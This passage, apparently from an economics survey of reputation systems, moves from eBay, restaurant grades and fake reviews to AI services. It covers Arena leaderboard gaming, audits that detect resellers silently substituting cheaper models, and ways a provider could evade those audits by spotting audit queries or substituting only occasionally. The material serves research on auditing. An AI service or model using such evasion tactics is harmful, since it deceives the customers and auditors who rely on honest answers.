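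Protection can also backfire. Cai, Jin, Liu and Zhou (2013) studied Eachnet, an early Chinese counterpart of eBay. In their model, protected buyers trust sellers more readily, which can attract dishonest sellers more than honest ones and encourage them to cheat more. In Eachnet's data, stronger protection led to less favorable evaluations from buyers. A refund disciplines a seller only if the seller pays for it. If the marketplace pays, buyers become less careful and sellers face no greater penalty for cheating than before.

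### A badge that is harder to earn

The Powerseller badge depended more on sales volume than on service. According to eBay's figures in Saeedi's draft, 76% of removals from the program were for low sales and 6% for poor feedback. Buyers still took the badge as eBay's endorsement of the seller. In September 2009, eBay replaced it with a Top Rated Seller badge, which also required very few disputes and very few low scores on detailed ratings.

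*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) models the change with three kinds of sellers. Some can provide only low quality, some always provide high quality, and strategic sellers provide high quality if they make an effort and medium quality if they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three kinds are equally common and that buyers value low, medium and high quality at $45, $65 and $85. Buyers pay the average value of sellers with the same badge status. Medium quality is enough for a badge under the lenient rule, but the strict rule requires high quality, and half of the strategic sellers decide that the badge is worth the effort.

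| Seller | Price under the lenient rule | Price under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always low quality | $45 | $52 |
| Strategic, makes no effort under either rule | $75 | $52 |
| Strategic, makes an effort only under the strict rule | $75 | $85 |
| Always high quality | $75 | $85 |

The strict badge informs buyers better because it no longer groups medium quality with high quality. It also disciplines strategic sellers, who now earn an extra $33 for effort, compared with nothing extra under the lenient rule. The worst sellers gain because buyers can no longer distinguish them from the strategic sellers who lost their badges.

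Hui and colleagues tested the model on about 400 categories of goods. An earlier draft, *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2019), reports that the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%. Under the new rules, some categories would lose fewer than a tenth of their badged sellers and others as many as half. The team could therefore compare strongly and weakly affected categories, a comparison the studies of May 2008 lacked.

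As the model predicts, prices rose for sellers who kept their badges and for those who had never had one, and fell for those who lost them. In the three months after the change, a 10% larger drop in the share of badged sellers brought 1.2% more new sellers into a category. This effect disappeared after six months, but the higher average quality of new sellers lasted. The best newcomers were better than before and the worst were worse. Of the newcomers, 87% were existing eBay sellers expanding into another category, and in the categories the change affected most, more of them already held badges elsewhere. The improvement therefore came at least partly from different people entering rather than from the same people working harder.

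The evidence of greater effort comes from sellers already in the market. The only group whose service improved significantly had lost the badge and regained it within three months. The model's strategic sellers would behave this way, but part of the pattern comes from how the sellers were grouped, because only those with a good later record could regain the badge. Some of them may have had a bad run followed by a normal one. Hui and colleagues estimate that buyers' welfare rose by about 2% overall.

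### Bad ratings before the exit

A seller who has been honest only to keep his customers can be expected to serve buyers worse just before he leaves the market, as sellers did in the last rounds of Bolton and colleagues' experiment.

Cabral and Hortaçsu studied eBay sellers' histories and found that sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average just before they left. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than a seller's first and hurt his sales much less.

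Bad ratings just before a seller exits are weaker evidence of moral hazard than they look. In the running example, quality never changes and a seller stops when his price falls below his cost of $52. Only a bad rating can push his price below that level, so his last rating is always bad even though his service is no worse. The average rating before exit is the same whether bad ratings drive sellers out or sellers who plan to leave serve buyers worse. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether service also got worse among sellers who left for reasons unrelated to their ratings, such as a move abroad.

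If a seller's quality is fixed, it is harder to explain why later negative ratings arrive faster, unless people complain more readily about a seller whom someone has already criticized.

### Cleaner kitchens or better choices

Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, but customers did not see the results. In November 1997, a television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. The county then passed an ordinance that required restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window starting in January 1998. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* uses this change to test whether information makes sellers improve.

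Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. With the cards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Because inspectors might simply have become more lenient, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors cannot influence. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

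Illness would also fall if customers moved from dirty restaurants to clean ones, without any kitchen becoming cleaner. But a simple calculation suggests that too few customers moved to explain the fall. Even if dirty restaurants caused every case of illness, losing 5% of their customers to perfectly clean ones would reduce illness by only 5%. Jin and Leslie concluded that switching did not fully explain the decrease and that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

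Later research has weakened the evidence from the hospital figures, however. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history struck the south of the state before the cards appeared, and that illness then fell similarly in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. Without the hospital figures, Jin and Leslie's data still show that customers responded to the grades, but lenient inspectors could again explain the rise in scores.

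A customer who avoids a restaurant with a B is protecting herself, because a kitchen that was dirty last month is probably dirty today. So if kitchens did improve, nobody had to punish them on principle. Restaurants are easier to discipline than barbershops, where the owner can treat each client differently.

Reputation may have kept some kitchens clean even without cards. In the magazine Choices, Jin and Leslie report that chain restaurants had better hygiene than others before 1998. They attribute this to the chains' reputations, since customers who know one branch form expectations about the rest. Better training could also explain it, and then chains would differ from other restaurants in ability as well as incentives.

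### When a seller's word is good enough

Pokémon cards are a modern counterpart to Jin and Kato's baseball cards. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, analyzed 960,029 fixed-price Pokémon card listings that 60,386 sellers posted on eBay between June and December 2025. In 4% of the listings, a professional company had graded the card for a fee. In 33%, the seller praised the card's condition with words such as "near mint", and in the rest the seller made no claim about condition.

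Their model explains why a free claim is sometimes believable. Suppose that 30% of cards are in good condition and worth $V, and the rest are worth nothing, so buyers pay 30% of V for a card with no claim. A seller who lies and is believed gains the other 70%, but the buyer then leaves a bad rating. That rating costs a seller with a top reputation $50 in future business and a seller with half that reputation $25. The top seller therefore loses money by lying when V is less than $71, and the other seller does when V is less than $36. Above those values, buyers only partly believe the claims. If a professional grade costs $20, the top seller should pay to have a good card graded when V is more than $100, and the other seller should when V is more than $64.

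The listings fit this division. Professional grading was most common for expensive cards from sellers with weak reputations, and sellers' own claims were most common for cheap cards from sellers with strong ones. A one-unit rise in Kido and Ohtsubo's reputation score was associated with prices about 8% higher for cards that sellers graded themselves. For professionally graded cards, where the model predicts no effect, it was associated with prices about 7% lower. Kido and Ohtsubo suggest that sellers with strong reputations price these cards to sell quickly.

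Reputation in this model works only by sanctioning. Each card's quality is a matter of chance, and sellers tell the truth when they would lose more than they gained by lying. But a model in which reputation only informs buyers would predict much the same pattern, in which sellers with better records rely on their own word for more valuable cards. Suppose some sellers are honest by nature, and buyers believe 80% of the claims made by sellers with a certain record. A seller with that record then gets 80% of a good card's value by describing it himself, so a $20 grade is worth buying once the card is worth more than $100. If buyers believed 90% of his claims because he had a better record, the threshold would be $200.

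The two models make different predictions about whether the same seller lies more often about expensive cards. Testing this would require buying the cards and having experts grade them, as Jin and Kato did. Kido and Ohtsubo also observed each listing only once, which they say limits what they can conclude about causes.

When Kido and Ohtsubo extend the model to repeated sales, it suggests professional grading as another remedy for the cold-start problem. Sellers with little reputation have the least to lose by lying. Some lie, their reputations fall further, and buyers stop believing any seller with a similar reputation. A professional grade lets a newcomer with a good card prove its condition, make the sale and start a record that will later support the newcomer's own claims. Kido and Ohtsubo could not test this prediction, which would require following sellers over time.

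### Buyers who say nothing

Estimates of what a seller's record is worth depend on how accurately ratings reflect buyers' experiences, and eBay's ratings reflected them poorly. In Nosko and Tadelis's data on sales between 2011 and 2014, the average seller had 99.3% positive ratings, the median seller had 100%, and a score of 98% put a seller in the bottom tenth. Yet buyers complained to customer service three times as often as they left a negative rating.

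Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, had already argued that many disappointed eBay buyers left no rating. They estimated the true rate of satisfaction partly from the number of trades in which one or both sides left no rating. Their method depended on buyers and sellers being able to rate each other freely, which eBay stopped allowing in May 2008.

If unhappy customers of every seller are equally likely to stay silent, better sellers will still have higher scores, but buyers will need many more ratings to tell sellers apart. Suppose most unhappy buyers leave no rating, so that only 0.5% of a good seller's ratings and 2% of a bad seller's are negative. A perfect record of ten ratings then multiplies the odds that a seller is good by only 1.2, and a perfect record of 100 multiplies them by 4.6. In the running example, 25 ratings were enough to identify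 nearly every seller.

Missing reviews mislead buyers more when they depend on the seller. Fradkin, Grewal, Holtz and Pearson (2015) ran experiments on Airbnb and found that guests who left a review because they were offered a coupon reported more bad experiences than guests who reviewed without one. They also found that guests who had socialized with their hosts left fewer negative reviews. A friendly host with a damp apartment can therefore have a better record than a distant host with a dry one, and collecting more ratings will not correct the error.

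Ratings may not discipline sellers if too few complaints reach the record to make cheating expensive. If half of the gutter cleaner's unhappy clients say nothing, each bad rating has to cost him twice as much as before, or 2.1 in later profits, to deter him. At a price of 2 per job, a marketplace could take that much from him only by banning him. Charm that keeps clients from complaining won't protect him from a ban forever, but it lowers the cost of skipping a job.

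### When every score rises

Scores can also drift upward. Horton and Golden (2015) found that average ratings on oDesk, the freelance website where Pallais ran her experiment, rose by about one star from the start of 2007 to mid-2014. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers (2015) found that Airbnb properties averaged 4.7 stars out of five, with 94% at 4.5 or higher.

Some of the rise in average ratings on oDesk could be real improvement, but Horton and Golden offer another explanation. Giving a bad rating is unpleasant and can bring retaliation, and the harm it does to a worker depends on other workers' ratings. Once most workers have 4.8 stars, a rating of four does serious damage, so a mildly disappointed employer gives five. The average then rises again, and a rating of four does even more damage.

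Rating inflation makes old and new ratings hard to compare. A rating of 4.5 from 2007 is better evidence of skill than one from 2014, so a website that averages a worker's whole history will understate the ability of its longest-serving workers. The argument for keeping every rating when quality is fixed assumes that raters' standards are fixed as well. A marketplace could correct for the drift by comparing each rating with others from the same month, but this stops working once nearly everyone has five stars.

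Rating inflation affects discipline differently. It makes each bad rating a heavier punishment but makes buyers less willing to give one. The threat of a bad rating still works against gross misconduct, which makes buyers angry enough to complain anyway. It fails against small lapses, such as late replies and careless formatting, because a bad rating is too severe a punishment for them. Because buyers withhold some bad ratings, a system that punishes sellers very effectively can become a poor source of information about them.

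### Bought and machine-written reviews

Some ratings don't describe a real experience. Brown and Morgan (2006) documented eBay sellers who bought their reputations. Xu, Liu, Wang and Stavrou (2015) described organized online markets where sellers on Alibaba's Chinese marketplace could order fake sales and feedback.

Convincing fake reviews are hard to identify, so Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) measured faking by comparing the same hotels' ratings on travel websites that let anyone post a review and on websites that accept reviews only from people who booked there. Ratings were more extreme on the open websites, especially for hotels with competitors nearby. Hotels therefore seem to fake more reviews when doing so is cheaper and they have nearby competitors.

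Language models have made fake reviews even cheaper, since anyone can now produce hundreds of varied, plausible ones in minutes. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and Britain banned fake reviews in April 2025. A verified review still requires a purchase, but a seller who secretly buys his own product gets back all but the marketplace's commission, so the review may cost him only a dollar or two.

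An L seller in the running example, whose genuine ratings are 45% good, needs about two fake good ratings for every three genuine ones to reach the 67% at which his record starts to count in his favor. Above that share, more ratings in the same proportions make buyers more certain that he is H. An H seller who buys a few good ratings to offset an unlucky bad one does not mislead buyers, because his record then looks as good as he is. So when quality is fixed, the harm from fakes depends on which sellers buy them. Fakes also hurt honest newcomers, because buyers who suspect fakes discount short, perfect records most. Ratings from before fakes became cheap keep their value.

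When sellers choose their effort, fake ratings do harm even if all sellers are equally able. The gutter cleaner does his jobs because a bad rating would cost him 1.05. If he can offset it with fake praise for 0.10, skipping a job saves him 0.40 and adds only about 0.04 to his expected spending on fakes. He will skip every job and still have a clean record.

Rivals can also post fake complaints. If each of a seller's jobs has a 10% chance of attracting one, the share of bad ratings rises from 15% to 23.5% when he makes an effort and from 55% to 59.5% when he doesn't. By Dellarocas's formula, the profit he loses to unfair punishment rises from 0.15 to 0.26 per job. If fake complaints fell on all sellers equally, buyers who are only trying to learn a fixed quality could allow for them. But a rival gains most by attacking the best seller nearby, and buyers who made the same allowance for everyone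 would underrate that seller.

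## Audits and simulations: AI services as sellers

An AI model sold over the internet resembles the web service that handles every request with the same program, because a company trains the model once and then uses it to answer every customer's questions. Answers vary because they are generated partly at random, but no customer gets more effort than another. If every customer gets the same model, users' opinions are noisy measurements of its quality, and a ranking site only has to combine them. But whoever runs the service decides which model answers each question, and customers can't see that choice.

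### Turning votes into scores

The best-known ranking site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also rates players of online games. It gives each model A a hidden quality R(A) and assumes that

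probability that A beats B = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The site then finds the qualities that make the actual votes most probable. Under this formula, odds multiply. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds are 1.5. If B also beats C in 60%, A should beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Arena reports qualities on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 60% win rate is a lead of about 70 points.

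Each vote is like a rating of a seller whose quality is fixed, but leading models are much closer in quality than the H and L sellers of the running example. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. That corresponds to a rating lead of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. A model that is 3 points better than its neighbor wins 50.4% of the votes between them, so it would take about 50,000 of those votes to show which is better. Most pairs on Arena get tens or hundreds. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which models rank at the top.

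A single score per model also underestimates how often the better of two closely related models wins. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on 1.8 million Arena votes. Based on their results against other models, Meta's larger Llama 3 70B should win 60.3% of its votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7% of 7,797. Across the site, votes between two versions of one model were as lopsided as if the gap between their scores were 37% larger. Closely related models give similar answers, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more reliably. Correcting for this hardly changes the ranking, but it matters more to a company that wants to know how much its new version improves on the old one.

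Voters may also want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) treats each user as having her own ranking of the models. Suppose 60% of users are programmers, who like three coding models equally and a fourth model less, and 40% are novelists, who prefer the fourth. Each coding model beats the fourth in 60% of votes, so the novelists' favorite ranks below all three. More votes would not help the novelists, because the score already measures the average preference correctly, and theirs differs from it.

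### Choosing what to submit

The companies that build the models decide what to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many unnamed variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

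Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would probably be too high by chance. A score based on n votes against close rivals has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes. With that many votes each, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high, enough to gain about seven places near the top of the ranking.

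Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a ranking without ties turns such noise into differences in rank.

The two sides disagreed more about the size of the advantage. The study gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard-error formula gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is reasonable if the variants are equally good.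 If they differ in quality, part of the gain is real, because the company has found its best model.

Since quality is fixed, the exaggeration fades as new votes arrive. If a variant is chosen for a lucky score on its first 1,000 votes and then collects 3,000 new ones, its 22 extra points shrink to between 5 and 6. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to label such scores "preliminary" until enough new votes had arrived. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants.

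A company can also publicly enter the same model several times. Hays and colleagues prove that this helps the company even when all voters have the same tastes and the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, as long as the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first and the site has enough models and votes. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy.

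Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model score higher than one its company ranked above it. Cohere's two identical copies scored 1069 and 1052. Under this rule, Cohere's top score would have been 1069 if it had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, and 1052 otherwise. Cohere could only have guessed which to rank first, so its top score would have averaged 1060.5, no better than from entering one copy. A company might still misreport its ranking to protect a model that competes on a narrower list, such as the list of models that anyone can download, but Hays and colleagues show that the gain from doing so disappears as votes accumulate.

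None of these remedies would stop companies from building models to please voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that imitates Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen on the site itself. But developers have the same incentive as Holmström's managers to work on whatever the audience takes as evidence of talent.

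In April 2025, LMArena listed a score for a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Meta had also released a downloadable model under that name. According to LMArena's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), Meta had customized the scored version to appeal to human voters. The site added the downloadable version separately. A buyer who chose the downloadable model because of the earlier score was relying on a rating of a different model. The site now requires companies that publish a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

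### Checking which model answers

An accurate ranking helps a customer only if she gets the model it describes. She often buys from a company that did not build the model. Meta, for example, publishes its Llama models for anyone to run, and many providers sell access to them. A provider can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers with less precision. The customer sees only the text that comes back.

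Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a statistical test for such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a copy of the original model, then measures how similar the answers are. For a simple example, suppose that the original answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the provider's version says "yes" only 60% of the time. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.68, two from the provider match with probability 0.52, and one from each match with probability 0.56. The test statistic is

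0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

If the two versions were the same, the measured difference between their answers would be zero on average. To see how large a difference chance alone could produce, the auditor can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the difference each time. Long answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically caught alterations such as quantization 77% of the time.

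In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, where an endpoint is one provider's version of one Llama model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the models Meta had published: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. All four endpoints at Together AI passed. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

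A failed test shows that a service is different, but not that it is worse or that anyone meant to deceive. The provider might have set up the software badly, and even a model's own developer may not run it exactly as published. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that one developer's official service applies a strong penalty against repeating words, which changes the answers but not the model.

### Resellers and substitutes

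A reseller has a stronger incentive to cheat when it offers an expensive model that only the developer can run. At March 2026 prices, a request with 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 1,000 of output cost 3 cents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.07 cents on DeepSeek-V3.2. A reseller that charged for Claude and served DeepSeek would cut the cost of the request by 98%.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. They found 17 services, which 187 academic papers had used, and audited three. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares the style of its answers with that of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, for example,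 "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

Not all 11 look like fraud. In four cases, the match was to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Some of these may be test errors. A match to the advertised model does not guarantee good service either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 84% at Google.

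Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, identify a model by asking it about facts so obscure that it can only just recall them. A model tends to repeat its own answers to such questions, including the wrong ones, while other models give different answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own earlier answers on 1.3% of these questions, while the model sold under that name on one reseller's platform disagreed with them on 43.8%. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine services.

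The older tests did worse in the same comparison. LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of the 16 genuine services. At that rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints. Zhang and colleagues, however, measured a false alarm rate of 3% in their own trials. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged one of the 16, but it flagged 29 of 30 when Fang and colleagues varied settings and hidden instructions, as honest resellers do. *AgentProv* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by recording which of several equivalent tools a model uses, since a provider's instructions may change the model's wording without changing its choice of tool.

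The audits with the highest and lowest rates of deviation both have obvious limitations. Zhang and colleagues, who reported the highest rate, chose popular shadow services rather than a random sample. *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reported the lowest rate, but it was published by BazaarLink, a reseller that benefits if resellers have a good reputation.

| Audit | What it covered | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that deviated |
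|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Nine providers of Llama models | 31 | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three shadow services | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | Six reseller platforms | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| BazaarLink | Resold models | 171 | 10 (6%) |

Of the endpoints that BazaarLink tested repeatedly, only two kept showing signs of substitution. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also found silent substitutions among ten commercial services, along with charges that differed from the announced prices.

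### Moral hazard returns

When a provider quantizes a model for everyone, one customer's bad experience still warns the next, as with the hotel that dismisses half its cleaners. The change may be hard to notice, but monitoring for it is cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, 2026) describes a test that requests a single token at a time, reads the probabilities the service reports for it, and detects changes as small as one step of further training.

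A reseller who decides what to serve request by request is closer to the barber. Fang and colleagues found signs that resellers treat customers differently. Of the seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 in both a cheap and a more expensive tier, five failed the audit in the cheap tier and one failed in the expensive tier. A review from a customer in the expensive tier would mislead a customer in the cheap one, even though both bought a model with the same name.

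A dishonest provider can also treat auditors better than customers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider can recognize an audit by its unusual questions and send them to the genuine model. To prevent this, Fang and colleagues use questions that look like ordinary trivia, and an auditor can generate new ones at any time. But a reseller could also substitute only occasionally. With two rounds of questions, their method catches a mixture 95% of the time only when a cheap substitute handles at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models.

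Customers' ratings are a poor defense against model substitution. At one shadow service, the model sold as "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues found that the real GPT-4o-mini got 44.6% of difficult science questions right and the substitute got 42.9%. A customer who knew the correct answers would need about 3,500 questions to notice the difference.

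By Dellarocas's formula, deterring a reseller from cheating costs an honest one c × α/(β − α) in unfair punishment, where c is what a reseller saves by substituting, and α and β are the chances of a bad report if he is honest and if he cheats. If customers complain about every wrong answer, α is 55.4% and β is 57.1%, so the cost is 33 times the saving. With an audit that has the error rates Zhang and colleagues measured for Gao and colleagues' test, α is 4.7% and β is 81.3%, and the cost falls to 6% of the saving, assuming that the reseller can't recognize the audit and that his honest settings don't trigger it.

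Disciplining sellers through audits assumes that they have something to lose. Of the 17 shadow services, 15 belonged to individuals whose identity customers could not verify, and four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. An operator whom customers cannot identify can respond to a bad audit by reopening under a new name.

### Markets of AI agents

AI models can also play the buyers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built and published, some AI agents shop for invented customers and others represent invented businesses. The agents search, exchange messages, negotiate and pay. Because the researchers specify what each customer wants, they can calculate how well each purchase serves that customer, which nobody can do with eBay data.

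The buying agents strongly favored the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. Ratings have little effect in such a market, because buyers who take the first offer don't compare sellers' records.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates a market more like car repair, where the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer doesn't. Four sellers set prices, and four customers each choose a seller or leave with a fixed payoff of 1.6. All eight are copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In the version with reputation, customers can recognize sellers from earlier rounds. In the other version, the sellers' labels change at random. Customers see only their own history, so the simulation tests repeated dealings, as in Bolton and colleagues' partners market, rather than a public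 record of ratings.

An advantage of simulated sellers is that copies of one model with the same instructions do not differ in honesty, whereas the students in Bolton and colleagues' experiment probably did. If the copies behave better when customers can recognize them, the likely reason is the threat of losing business. Researchers can also create a commitment type by instructing a seller always to be honest, and then see how buyers respond.

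The same uniformity is a weakness on the buyers' side. Ten copies of a model that all misread a product description in the same way provide only one opinion, because their errors are not independent. Running the repair market 50 times, as the researchers did for each one-round version, measures GPT-5.1's behavior precisely, but it can't show how many human customers would bother to leave a rating, fear retaliation or avoid a seller out of anger. The agents also knew that the other seven players were AIs, and people may treat a human seller differently.

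Simulated buyers are more reliable for testing how a rule works than for predicting how people will respond to it. Bakshi and colleagues used them only for testing. Arena shows two answers at a time, so its votes can't reveal what happens when a third is added. The researchers therefore asked AI judges to choose among three answers, one of them from a near-copy of another model in the set. The near-copy drew votes mostly from the model it copied, changing the odds between the other two answers by about 10%. The effect was weaker when they compared choices on the same prompt, and it was clear for only two of the four judges.

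This objection is weaker where AI agents do the shopping. A simulation that uses the same model and instructions as those agents would then test the real buyers, though its results might not hold after the model is next updated.
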